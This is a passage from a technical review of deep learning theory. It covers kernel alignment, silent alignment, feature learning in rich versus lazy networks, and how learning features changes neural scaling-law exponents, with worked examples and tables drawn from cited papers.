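where |y|² is the sum of the squared outputs and Tr K, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of K. If the target is a single eigenfunction, the alignment on a large test set is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the alignment with φ₂ is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. If training raises the second eigenvalue to 0.1, the alignment rises to 9%.

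Simpler measures of kernel change did not detect the effect. The size of the difference between the initial and final kernels mostly reflected how far the weights had moved, whether or not the movement helped with the task. When both kernels were first rescaled to the same size, the size of their difference stayed almost constant across all output scales and sample sizes, as did centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between two kernels.

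These measures compare whole kernels, but the polynomial targets occupy only a few of a kernel's many directions. In the example, the alignment becomes nine times larger, but the similarity score between the old and new kernels is still 0.996, where 1 means they are identical apart from their scale.

### Rich and lazy networks compared

In the polynomial experiments, reducing the output scale s lowered the test error both before and after the threshold sample size P*. The improvement was small on small datasets and grew with P. Richer networks also had a smaller share of initialisation variance at every sample size, which is why they reached P* later. Their alignment was higher and increased with P.

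The amount of feature learning depended on the target as well as on s. Networks that learned a linear target became lazy at a smaller output scale than those that learned higher-degree polynomials.

The average prediction of rich networks approaches that of an infinitely wide network that learns features (the mean-field limit), whereas averaging lazy networks recovers the prediction of the infinite-width tangent kernel. Rich networks can therefore outperform the fixed kernel even though initialisation variance adds to their error, because their average prediction is better.

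Richer convolutional networks also had lower errors at every sample size in the animal and vehicle experiment. But feature learning does not help on every task. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) note in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* that fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent on standard image datasets often do no better in the rich regime. The polynomial targets are a favourable case for feature learning because they depend on only one direction of the input.

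### Enlarging one eigenvalue

To imitate rich training, Atanasov and colleagues increased the eigenvalue of the target function in the noisy random-feature model and left the other eigenvalues alone. In the earlier single-feature example, let the feature be √λ φ + ε, where φ is the target, λ is the signal variance and ν is the variance of the noise ε. The plateau is then

ν/(λ + ν).

With ν = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts this plateau from 0.091 to 0.0099. If the noise variance also grows tenfold, to 1, the plateau stays at 0.091.

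The benefit therefore depends on how one assumes the noise scales with the signal. If the noise is proportional to the signal, as in the earlier comparison of network widths, enlarging an eigenvalue cannot lower the plateau. Atanasov and colleagues found that enlarging an eigenvalue did lower the plateau, but this requires the noise to grow more slowly than the signal.

Even with fixed noise, the enlargement does not explain why rich networks have a later threshold. For large P, the part of the target that the model has not learned contributes an error of about (κ/(Pλ))², where κ is the effective ridge, and the noise contributes about ν/λ. Making λ ten times larger divides the first error by 100 but the second by only 10. The two are equal at

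P* ≈ κ/√(λν),

so the threshold comes about three times earlier. With κ = 1 and ν = 0.001, it drops from about 32 examples to 10. A later threshold would require the noise variance to fall by more than a factor of ten while the signal variance rises by a factor of ten. Rich training must therefore also make the kernels of different networks more alike.

### Alignment that grows with the dataset

A fixed enlargement also gives too large a benefit on small datasets. The errors below are for the same single feature, with a noise variance of 0.001 and an effective ridge of 100. They omit the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is close to 1 here.

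| Sample size P | No enlargement (λ = 1) | Fixed enlargement (λ = 11) | Growing enlargement (λ = 1 + 0.1√P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 23% | 78% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.70% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.92% | 0.017% | 0.079% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.0092% | 0.0092% |

With the fixed enlargement, ten examples are enough to reduce the error from 83% to 23%. A real network could not do this, because it has to learn from the same ten examples which direction to strengthen. If the enlargement grows as √P, the error at P = 10 hardly changes, while the error at P = 10,000 is as low as with the fixed enlargement. The learning curve is also steeper, with the unlearned part of the error falling as 1/P³ instead of 1/P² once λ is roughly proportional to √P. Atanasov and colleagues found that the learning curves from this version resembled those of rich networks more closely.

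They took the √P rule from Paccolat and colleagues, who studied a different quantity. In their main task, the inputs are random points in d dimensions and the label depends on only one coordinate. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons and a very small output scale, then compared the size of the first-layer weights on the informative coordinate with their size on the other coordinates.

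Early in training, the examples push the weights on the informative coordinate in the same direction, and these weights grow exponentially. On the other coordinates, the pushes from different examples would cancel in an infinite dataset, but with P examples they leave a random imbalance of order 1/√P. The uninformative weights grow at the same exponential rate but are smaller by a factor of about √P. The measured ratio between the two sets of weights followed this rule in five and ten dimensions.

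Rich training appears to help on this task mostly by making the network less sensitive to uninformative coordinates. When Paccolat and colleagues shrank those coordinates by the measured ratio before training, a lazy network did almost as well as a rich one. They also saw alignment in a network with 16 convolutional layers that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Before training, none of the kernel's ten leading eigenfunctions stood out as a predictor of the labels. After training, the first accounted for most of what the ten together could express of the labels.

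None of this implies that the target's eigenvalue grows as √P. The rule describes a ratio of weights in a classification task, and Atanasov and colleagues assume the eigenvalue's growth in their regression model rather than derive it. The growth also cannot continue indefinitely in the networks that inspired it, because the kernel approaches a limiting form as the ratio of weights increases. That form still depends linearly on the uninformative coordinates, so the target's share of the kernel should level off.

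In a later model, the enlargement results from training. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) let gradient descent reweight the initial features. This improves the exponent for training time only on hard tasks.

### Silent alignment

Training from small initial weights is one way to align the kernel with the target. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* that this alignment can happen before the training error noticeably falls, and called the effect silent alignment.

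The calculation is simplest for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = aᵀWx, where W holds the first-layer weights and a the second-layer weights. Let the target be u·x, where u is a direction of length 1, and suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions. While the output is still tiny, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = Wu, dW/dt = auᵀ.

Each layer drives the growth of the other, but only along u. The sum a + Wu grows as eᵗ, while the parts of W that respond to other directions stay at their small initial values. The tangent kernel of this network is

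K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + |a|² x·x′.

Once the growing part dominates, W is approximately auᵀ, and the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = |a|² [x·x′ + (u·x)(u·x′)].

The kernel becomes twice as strong along u as along any other direction in a time of order 1, however small the initial weights are. The error starts to fall only at a time of about ln(1/w₀²), where w₀ is the typical size of the initial weights. This is about 9 for w₀ = 0.01. From then on, |a|² increases but the form of the kernel stays the same.

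Silent alignment explains why regression with the final kernel can match a trained network. The kernel changes only in scale while the network fits the data, and scale does not affect the predictions of kernel regression without a ridge.

The same happened in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1. Atanasov and colleagues first whitened the images, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. The alignment settled at a training time of about 50, and the error began to fall at about 300.

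Without whitening, the two stages overlap. The early kernel favours directions in which the inputs vary most, and it aligns with the target while the network fits the data. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the final kernel predicted the network's outputs less accurately as the input variance became more uneven across directions, though still much better than the initial kernel. The stages are also less separate in deeper networks, where smaller initial weights increase the time to align and the time to reduce the error in the same way, although alignment still came first in experiments.

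In a linear network with L layers of weights, the final kernel is L times as strong along u as along other directions. With ten-dimensional inputs, the alignment rises from 10% to 18% for L = 2 and to 25% for L = 3. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the network can only align with the part of u that lies in the span of the training inputs. Alignment with the full target therefore increases with P only until the training inputs span the whole space, so linear networks give no evidence that alignment grows as √P on large datasets.

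Silent alignment suggests why the kernels of rich networks vary less. As the initial weights shrink, the kernel follows nearly the same path from every initialisation, and Atanasov and colleagues used this to explain the later threshold in the polynomial experiments. The inputs were points on a sphere, so they varied equally in all directions, as the theory requires. But the initial weights were not very small, so the theory is only a rough guide here. An output scale of 0.1 in a network with three layers of weights corresponds to weights at 0.46 of their standard size, since 0.46³ is about 0.1.

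### A single gradient step

Networks with larger initial weights can also align with the target early in training. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculated the effect of one gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network. They then fitted the second layer by ridge regression on new examples. In their calculation, the sample size P, the width N and the input dimension d grow large in proportion to each other.

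The step is approximately rank-one, meaning that it shifts every neuron's input weights along the same direction. That direction is Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their correct outputs. This sum estimates the linear part of the target.

The new direction stands out from the random initial weights only if the step is large enough. Let θ be the size of the step multiplied by μ₁, the linear coefficient of the activation function. For N = d and a linear target without label noise, the condition is θ²(1 + d/P) > 1. When it holds, the squared cosine of the angle between the leading direction of the weights and the target direction is

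[1/(1 + d/P)] × [1 − 1/(θ²(1 + d/P))].

For θ = 2 this gives:

| Sample size P | Squared cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| d/10 | 0.09 |
| d | 0.44 |
| 10d | 0.70 |
| unlimited | 0.75 |

A direction stands out even with very few examples, but it is mostly sampling noise. More data improves the estimate until the step size becomes the limit. In the theory, alignment therefore increases with P, as in the polynomial experiments, but it levels off instead of following √P.

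Ba and colleagues also provide some support for keeping the noise fixed while the signal grows. They proved that Gaussian equivalence still holds after the weights change, provided the steps are small and the activation function is odd (h(−u) = −h(u)). Training then alters the linear part of each feature but not the noise variance μ⋆². However, this noise comes from the neurons' nonlinearity, and the result does not show how training affects the variation of the tangent kernel between initialisations.

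For any ratio of P, N and d, one small step lowers the test error if the target and the activation function both have a linear part, but not below the error of the best linear function of the inputs. The polynomials of degree 2 to 4 have no linear part, so the theory of small steps predicts no benefit on the quadratic and quartic targets, even though rich networks beat the infinite-width kernel on them. Much larger steps, whose size grows as √N, can bring the error below this limit for some targets. Gaussian equivalence can also fail when the first layer trains for longer, so one small step is an incomplete model of rich training.

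Features can align with the data without aligning with the task. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) extends the one-step analysis to networks with many linear layers and examines when the learned features generalise better than the initial ones. This depends on the strength of a rank-one signal and on how well the signal lines up with the direction that determines the correct outputs. Depth also matters, because the effective strength of the update at layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1). With the same step size, it is 14 times as large at the third layer as at the first.

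### Deep Bayesian linear regression

The gain from learning features also depends on a network's width relative to the size of the dataset. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) calculated this gain for deep linear networks in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*. They used Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, starting with a Gaussian distribution over weights and keeping only the weights that fit the training data. The test error is an average over the remaining weights.

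They compared networks in which the data determine every layer with random-feature models, in which the data determine only the last layer. For ℓ hidden layers of width N, finite width changes the error of both by the same leading amount,

ℓ(P/N) × [(1 − P/d)(1 − v) + τ²],

where P is smaller than the input dimension d, v is the variance of the network's outputs before it sees any data (relative to the target's), and τ² is the variance of the label noise. This correction can be positive or negative. Without label noise, finite width raises the error if v is below 1 and lowers it if v is above 1, whether or not the features adapt.

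The advantage of learned features appears only at order (P/N)². If the width is ten times the sample size, the shared correction is of order 0.1 and the advantage is of order 0.01. At a hundred times the sample size, they are of order 0.01 and 0.0001. Random features could produce the same improvement at finite width, so such an improvement is not in itself evidence of feature learning.

The difference is much larger in narrow networks. When a hidden layer is narrower than the input, the error of the random-feature model diverges as P approaches the width of that layer, even without label noise. The network that learns all its layers has no such peak. At a given sample size, the random-feature model can also do best at an intermediate width, whereas the fully trained network does best when as wide or as narrow as possible.

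The small advantage at large width is consistent with the modest benefit of rich training on small datasets, but the calculation does not cover most of the polynomial experiments. It assumes P is much smaller than N, while those experiments trained networks of width 1,000 on up to 10,000 examples. It also uses a fixed scale for the initial weights, so the features move less as the width grows. In the mean-field limit the features keep moving, and the benefit of learning them need not disappear.

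## When feature learning changes the scaling exponent

Atanasov and colleagues strengthened the signal along the target by hand. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues let training strengthen it. Their derivation explains why this improves the exponent for training time on hard tasks (source exponent β below 1) but not on easy ones.

### Training the mixing matrix

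The model extends the noise-free random-feature model. The fixed features z are the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width kernel, scaled so that their variances are its eigenvalues. The target is w*·z, and the prediction is

f = w·Az/K,

where the random matrix A again mixes the fixed features into K features. Gradient descent now changes A as well as w, at a rate proportional to a constant γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the variance factor 1/(1 − γ) in earlier formulas.) Setting γ = 0 gives the lazy model, and a larger γ makes training richer.

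Ordinary gradient descent on A would make model size irrelevant. Even with K = 1, training could turn A's single row into w*, and the model would fit the target perfectly with one feature. To prevent this, Bordelon and colleagues multiplied each update of A by A₀ᵀA₀/K, where A₀ is the initial matrix, so that every row of A remains a linear combination of the initial rows.

An equivalent model is f = w·RA₀z/K, in which A₀ is frozen and gradient descent trains w and a square matrix R that starts as the identity. The model can recombine its K initial features, but it cannot produce a feature outside their span. Its error therefore cannot be lower than the lowest error of a regression on the initial features, which depends on K.

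In most of the analysis, each training step uses a new batch of examples. Bordelon and colleagues solved the model with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the random matrices with a closed set of equations for averages. The solutions agreed with simulations on an easy task (β = 1.2) and a hard one (β = 0.4).

### Why the kernel keeps growing on hard tasks

The new exponent comes from feedback between the loss and the kernel. When K and the batches are very large, training adds a component along the target to the kernel, as in the alignment experiments, and multiplies all the kernel's eigenvalues by a common factor m(t), which grows from 1. Bordelon and colleagues found that this factor determines the exponent.

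The error in eigenfunction φₖ shrinks at a rate λₖm(t), so the model behaves like a lazy one that has trained for an effective time

t_eff = ∫ m(t) dt.

By then it has learned the eigenfunctions with λₖt_eff greater than about 1. The rest of the target contributes a loss proportional to t_eff^(−β). In the lazy regime m stays at 1, so the loss falls as t^(−β).

In the rich regime, m grows at a rate proportional to γ times the covariance between the target and the remaining error. This covariance falls with the same exponent as the loss. Call that exponent χ, and suppose that it is below 1. Then

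- m grows as t^(1−χ), the integral of t^(−χ);
- t_eff grows as t^(2−χ);
- the loss falls as t^(−β(2−χ)).

The last exponent must equal χ, so χ = β(2 − χ), which gives

χ = 2β/(1 + β).

This is below 1 only if β is below 1, as assumed. For β = 0.5, the time exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Halving the loss then takes 2.8 times as many steps instead of 4 times.

Successive corrections lead to the same answer. Repeatedly calculating β(2 − χ), starting from the lazy exponent of 0.5, gives 0.75, 0.625, 0.69 and so on, converging to 0.67. The first correction is too large because it estimates the kernel's growth from the lazy loss, which falls too slowly.

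On an easy task the loss falls faster than 1/t, so the integral converges and the kernel stops growing. If the kernel settles at three times its initial size and β = 1.5, the loss is eventually about 5 times lower (3^1.5) than if the kernel had stayed at its initial size, but it still falls as t^(−1.5).

The weights can stop growing on an easy task, where the target's norm under the initial kernel is finite, but must keep growing on a hard one. When Bordelon and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer linear networks without the restriction on A, the sum of squared output weights levelled off on an easy task but kept growing as t^(1−χ) on a hard one.

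A small γ delays the new exponent but does not change it. In the lazy phase, the kernel's relative growth is about γt^(1−β), which reaches 1 at a time of about γ^(−1/(1−β)). With all constants set to 1, this time is about 100 for β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. Bordelon and colleagues' estimate gives 1,000 because it applies the later growth law from the start.

The derivation treats training as continuous, but gradient descent takes discrete steps and becomes unstable when the learning rate times the kernel's largest eigenvalue exceeds about 2. Uniform kernel growth has the same effect as raising the learning rate. For β = 0.5, the kernel grows tenfold when training becomes a thousand times longer. The learning rate therefore has to start well below the stability limit, and the faster power law cannot continue forever at a fixed learning rate.

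### The four parts of the loss

With a finite number of features and finite batches, the loss is approximately a sum of four power laws:

E ≈ t^(−βh) + K^(−a·min(β,2)) + (1/K) t^(−(1−1/a)h) + (η/B) t^(−(2−1/a)h).

Here a is the capacity exponent, η the learning rate and B the batch size. The formula omits constant factors. In the lazy regime h = 1, and in the rich regime h is the larger of 1 and 2/(1 + β).

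The first term is the loss of an infinitely large model trained with exact gradients. The second is the part of the target that K features cannot express. The third comes from the randomness of those features during training, and the fourth from the random choice of examples in each batch.

Feature learning replaces t with t^h in the formula. On a hard task this speeds up the first, third and fourth terms but leaves the second unchanged, because training cannot add to the span of the initial features. On an easy task h = 1, so none of the exponents change. (For easy tasks the second term is too optimistic. The third stops falling at about K^(−a), which gives the lazy model's width exponent of a × min(β, 1).)

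The fourth term falls faster than the first on every hard task, so the noise from small batches does not affect the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues suggest this is why such noise has had little effect in experiments where networks see each example only once. The noise matters in the long run only on very easy tasks, those with β above 2 − 1/a.

The improvement does not extend to training repeatedly on a fixed dataset. With P examples and unlimited training, the error falls as P^(−a·min(β,2)), as in the lazy regime. This fits the explanation based on uniform kernel growth, since a kernel's scale does not affect the final predictions without a ridge penalty. The steeper learning curves of rich networks on polynomial targets must therefore have another cause, such as a change in the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

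### The best use of a computing budget

For a fixed amount of computation C, again proportional to K × t, the best division on a hard task makes the first two terms of the loss equally large. The loss then falls as C to the power of minus

aβ/(a + 1) in the lazy regime and 2aβ/(a(1 + β) + 2) in the rich regime.

For a = 1.5, the exponents are:

| β | Time, lazy | Time, rich | Compute, lazy | Compute, rich |
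|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The time exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks. The compute exponent improves less, because feature learning does not make the model use its features more efficiently. For β = 0.5, halving the loss takes about seven times as much computation in the rich regime and ten times as much in the lazy regime.

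Feature learning also changes the best model size for a given amount of compute C. In the rich regime with β = 0.5, model size K should grow as C^0.47 and training time t as C^0.53, compared with C^0.40 and C^0.60 in the lazy regime. Rich models learn faster, so their size limits their performance sooner, and more of any extra compute should go into making them larger.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

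There is no guarantee that nonlinear networks follow exponents from a linear model. Bordelon and colleagues first tested them on functions of a point on a circle, where the initial kernel's eigenfunctions are waves. The targets were sums of waves whose amplitudes fell as k^(−q), where k is the frequency. The networks had four layers of weights, a width of 512 and the activation function ReLU raised to a power n. For these networks

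a = 2n and β = (2q − 1)/(2n).

The researchers could therefore vary the difficulty by changing either the target or the network. With q = 2, for instance, ordinary ReLU (n = 1) gives β = 1.5, an easy task. Squaring the ReLU (n = 2) gives β = 0.75, which makes the same target hard and lowers the predicted time exponent from 1.5 to 0.86. Measured loss curves closely followed the predictions for changes to both the target and the activation function. Feature learning left the exponent unchanged on easy tasks.

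The next tests used images. The researchers used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to create MNIST-1M, an enlarged set of handwritten digits that let them train for a long time without repeating examples. The initial kernel of a small convolutional network gave a lazy exponent of 0.3, which implies a rich exponent of 0.46. The measured curves agreed well with this prediction.

For a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-5M, a similar enlargement of CIFAR-10, the initial kernel gave a ≈ 2 and β ≈ 0.075. At this β, the predicted exponent rises from 0.075 in the lazy regime to 0.14 in the rich regime, so halving the loss would take about 140 times as many steps instead of about 10,000 times as many. The richest networks followed the rich-regime prediction at first, then improved faster than that. Bordelon and colleagues suggested that the networks' features may have moved outside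 the initial span.

The researchers also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next word. Rich training roughly doubled the exponent, and the prediction fitted the early part of the curve fairly well. This is a weaker test than the others because they fitted the lazy exponent to a loss curve instead of deriving it from the kernel, and used the first correction, β(2 − β), for the rich one. The theory also assumes a squared-error loss, which this experiment did not use.

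Other work supports the model's assumption that rich networks learn a target's components in the same order as lazy ones, though it is not evidence for the model's exponent. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates the eigenfunctions of common kernels with polynomials of the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the components in it, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. On CIFAR-5M, fully connected networks in the rich regime learned these polynomials in the order that the kernel's eigenvalues predict.

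### The source hypothesis

From these results, Bordelon and colleagues proposed the source hypothesis, that feature learning improves scaling exponents only when β is below 1. Many real datasets appear to fall in this range, so the hypothesis implies that lazy networks poorly predict scaling on real data.

The formula from Bordelon and colleagues also implies that models rank in the same order under lazy and rich training, since 2β/(1 + β) increases with β. One could then compare network designs by their initial kernels, without training the networks. Bordelon and colleagues said this prediction needs more testing.

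Later results on deep linear networks support the dividing line at β = 1 but differ on the exponent below it. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) again found an exponent of 2β/(1 + β) on hard tasks and no improvement on easy ones, and concluded that the exponent is the same at every depth.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, dispute that conclusion. They proved that with L layers of weights the exponent on hard tasks is

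Lβ/(1 + (L − 1)β).

For L = 2 this is the earlier formula. The proof follows the size of the linear function that the network computes, which grows as t_eff^((1−β)/2) as the network learns a hard target. Each layer contributes the Lth root of this size, and the kernel contains squared products of L − 1 layers, so the kernel grows as t_eff^((1−β)(L−1)/L), which is faster in deeper networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan had used the two-layer growth law at every depth.

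For β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Layers of weights L | Time exponent | Increase in training time that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2.0 times |

On easy tasks depth does not change the exponent, and at β = 1 it adds only a logarithmic factor.

When the initial weights are small, deeper networks take longer to start learning. If the weights start at 1% of their standard size, the delay is of order 5 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. The exponents describe the loss after this delay. With weights of standard size, the same exponents hold on hard tasks, but only for inputs of very high dimension. In simulations, the fitted exponents approached the predictions as the dimension increased, but more slowly in deeper networks.

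Experiments have not settled how far the depth formula applies. When Watanabe and colleagues trained linear networks on a task derived from CIFAR-5M, with β about 0.48, the loss fell faster in deeper networks. Deeper ReLU networks also reached lower losses on a hard task, but not consistently on an easy one. However, the networks in the circle experiments had four layers of weights, and their curves matched the two-layer formula. For β = 0.5, the two-layer formula gives an exponent of 0.67, while the depth formula would give 0.80 for a four-layer network. If the depth formula does carry over to nonlinear networks, comparing initial kernels is not enough to rank networks of different depths. A four-layer network with β = 0.5 would learn faster in the long run than a two-layer network with β = 0.6, whose exponent is 0.75.

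A more serious challenge to the source hypothesis concerns sample size. *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a model that keeps the kernel's eigenfunctions but trains each one's strength separately. The model learns from a fixed set of examples with noisy labels, and training stops early to avoid fitting the noise.

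Feature learning can change the scaling exponent when the target's largest coefficients do not belong to the largest eigenvalues. Suppose the target's jth largest coefficient belongs to the eigenfunction at position j^q, and the squared coefficients fall as j^(−(p+1)). With the best stopping time, the error of a fixed kernel falls as P^(−p/(p+q)), where P is the sample size. The trained kernel's error falls nearly as fast as P^(−p/(p+1)), the rate for a kernel whose eigenvalues are in the same order as the target's coefficients.

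When q = 1, the eigenfunctions are already in the right order and the two rates are equal, even on a hard task. This agrees with the result of Bordelon and colleagues for repeated data. When q is above 1, training the eigenvalues can improve the exponent on an easy task as well. For example, when a = 1.5, p = 4 and q = 2, the target uses only the eigenfunctions at positions 1, 4, 9 and so on. Its source exponent is p/(aq) = 1.33 and its norm under the initial kernel is finite, so the task is easy. Training the eigenvalues still raises the sample-size exponent from 0.67 to nearly 0.80.

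The source exponent measures only how much of the target lies beyond each position in the kernel's order, so it does not reflect how many of the earlier eigenfunctions are irrelevant. One example of misalignment, given by Li and Lin, is a target that depends on only a few input coordinates and so leaves most eigenfunctions unused. The polynomial targets on which rich networks had an advantage in earlier experiments similarly depended on a single direction. The hypothesis is therefore safest as a statement about training time on targets whose coefficients follow the kernel's order.

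In the extreme case, all the eigenvalues are equal and the initial kernel provides no order. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for inputs that vary equally in d directions. One of its models is a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input coordinate by two trainable weights. Penalising the squares of these weights is equivalent to penalising the absolute values of their products, which favours solutions that use few coordinates.

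If the target's squared coefficients fall as k^(−c), with c above 1, this network's error falls approximately as P^(−(1−1/c)) while P is much smaller than d. This assumes noisy labels and suitable regularisation. For c = 2, the error falls approximately as 1/√P. The same exponent holds for networks with quadratic neurons, with P/d in place of P. Ordinary linear regression has no such power law, because P examples give information about only P of the d directions. With d = 10,000 and P = 1,000, linear regression leaves at least 90% of the target's variance unexplained.

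Quadratic networks can also produce power laws in training time that do not come from the initial kernel's eigenvalues. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) studies a target made of many quadratic neurons whose strengths follow a power law, again with inputs that vary equally in all directions. When a network is trained on this target outside the lazy regime, its loss falls as a power of time. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) describes how such a curve can arise when the initial weights are very small. The network learns each feature suddenly, at a time that depends on the feature's growth rate. If the growth rates and the features' contributions to the loss both follow power laws, the sudden drops in loss add up to a smooth power law.

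These results on training time assume unlimited data. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier work had not explained how the test error of a network that learns features depends jointly on the number of examples and the size of the model. It studies this dependence in quadratic networks with inputs that have power-law variances.

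## Learning features that are absent at initialisation

Training can change a network's features either by reweighting those present at initialisation or by learning ones that were absent. The trainable-projection model of Bordelon and colleagues allows only reweighting, because its features stay in the span of the initial ones. Li and Lin's model also only reweights, since it trains a kernel's eigenvalues and keeps its eigenfunctions fixed.

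The difference between reweighting and discovery matters when the target depends on one hidden direction u among many. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between u and a random direction is typically about 0.1, and only about one random direction in 20 million has a cosine above 0.5. A network with a few thousand random neurons therefore almost certainly starts with no neuron close to u. Reweighting must build the target from neurons that point elsewhere, whereas discovery turns a neuron towards u.

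An infinitely wide network has neurons in every direction, so no feature is strictly absent from its kernel. But the kernel gives u no more weight than any other direction, so a feature that is missing at finite width still takes many examples to learn at infinite width.

### The cost of random features

A learner that can only combine K random linear features of the input can fail to learn even a linear target, u·x. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that if K is at most half the input dimension d, such a learner almost certainly leaves at least a quarter of the target's variance unexplained, however much data it has.

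In their main theorem, the target is a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs. The features can be almost any functions chosen without knowledge of the target, including the outputs of deep random networks. Fitting the neuron to a squared error of 1/50 requires either the number of features or the size of their weights to grow exponentially with d.

The proof uses a wave-like function of w·x, where w is a long vector in a random direction. Any fixed function is almost uncorrelated with such a wave, so a modest combination of fixed features cannot fit it. But about 6d² ReLU neurons add up to the wave, so features that could fit each neuron could also fit the wave.

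The theorem rules out only very accurate fits. Its target neuron has a weight vector of length d³, so its outputs are much larger than the allowed error. Rescaling the weight vector to length 1 reduces the allowed squared error to 1/(50d⁶), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100.

For rough fits, the relevant limit is that kernels and random features learn a target one polynomial degree at a time. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved this limit for kernels that treat all directions alike. A ReLU neuron has components of degree 1 and of every even degree. For d = 100 and a weight vector of length 1, this gives the following plateaus:

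| Number of examples | Share of the neuron's variance left unlearned |
|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | at least 27% |
| 10,000 to 100 million | at least 3.3% |
| 100 million to 1 trillion | at least 1.4% |

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) report in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* that a trained network with one hidden neuron needs only about d log d examples, which is about 460 for d = 100, ignoring constants. The neuron has only d weights to learn, and the first gradient steps move them towards u, as in the one-step theory of Ba and colleagues.

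### Inputs with low-dimensional structure

The large gap between kernels and networks depends on the inputs varying equally in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues also studied inputs that vary more along the directions that matter. Their target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along each of these as along each of the others. A kernel then behaves as if the input had the effective dimension

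d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

and it needs about d_eff^q examples to learn the degree-q part of the target. For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, this gives:

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 66,000 |

At a ratio of 64, the kernel does as well as it would if it were given the 16 relevant directions in advance. The lowest error that a network of a given width can reach does not depend on the ratio, because its neurons can point along the relevant directions at any ratio. This result concerns what a network can represent, and training does not fully achieve it. In simulations with these dimensions, the test error of trained networks also rose as the ratio fell, but much less than that of kernel regression.

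This may explain why kernels do well on some image datasets. Most of the variation in natural images is in their coarse structure, which also largely determines the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 60,000 pictures of clothing. A two-layer network, random features and kernel regression had similar accuracy on the original images. When they added noise to the fine detail, which spreads the variation more evenly across directions, random features and kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network. Learning new features is therefore most useful when the label depends on directions other than those in which the inputs vary most.

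### A threshold for each feature

With many hidden directions of different strengths, a network may discover them one at a time. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated when each one becomes learnable. A "teacher" network with k hidden neurons generates the training answers,

y = Σᵢ vᵢ h(wᵢ·x) + noise,

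where the inputs are Gaussian, the directions wᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, h is the activation function, and the noise has variance τ². The strengths vᵢ fall from one feature to the next. The number of neurons k is proportional to the input dimension d, and the sample size P is much larger than d.

They considered an ideal (Bayesian) learner that knows everything about the teacher except its directions, and averages over all the directions that remain plausible after it has seen the data. Its error is a lower limit for any training method. To find what it can learn about one feature, Nguyen and Barbier subtracted its prediction for all the others. The remaining uncertainty about the others acts as extra noise with a variance equal to the test error E. The signal-to-noise ratio of feature i is then

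Λᵢ = (P/d) vᵢ² / (τ² + E),

and the learner can recover the feature only if Λᵢ exceeds a critical value that depends on the activation function.

The transition is abrupt. Let c be the overlap between the true direction and a plausible one, which is 0 if the data reveal nothing about the direction and 1 if they determine it exactly. For a purely cubic activation with variance 1, c is the value that maximises

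Λc³ + c + ln(1 − c).

The first term favours directions close to the true one, because they fit the data better. The other terms favour an overlap of zero, because far more directions are nearly perpendicular to the true one than are close to it. The maximum is at c = 0 until Λ reaches 1.46, where it jumps to c = 0.64.

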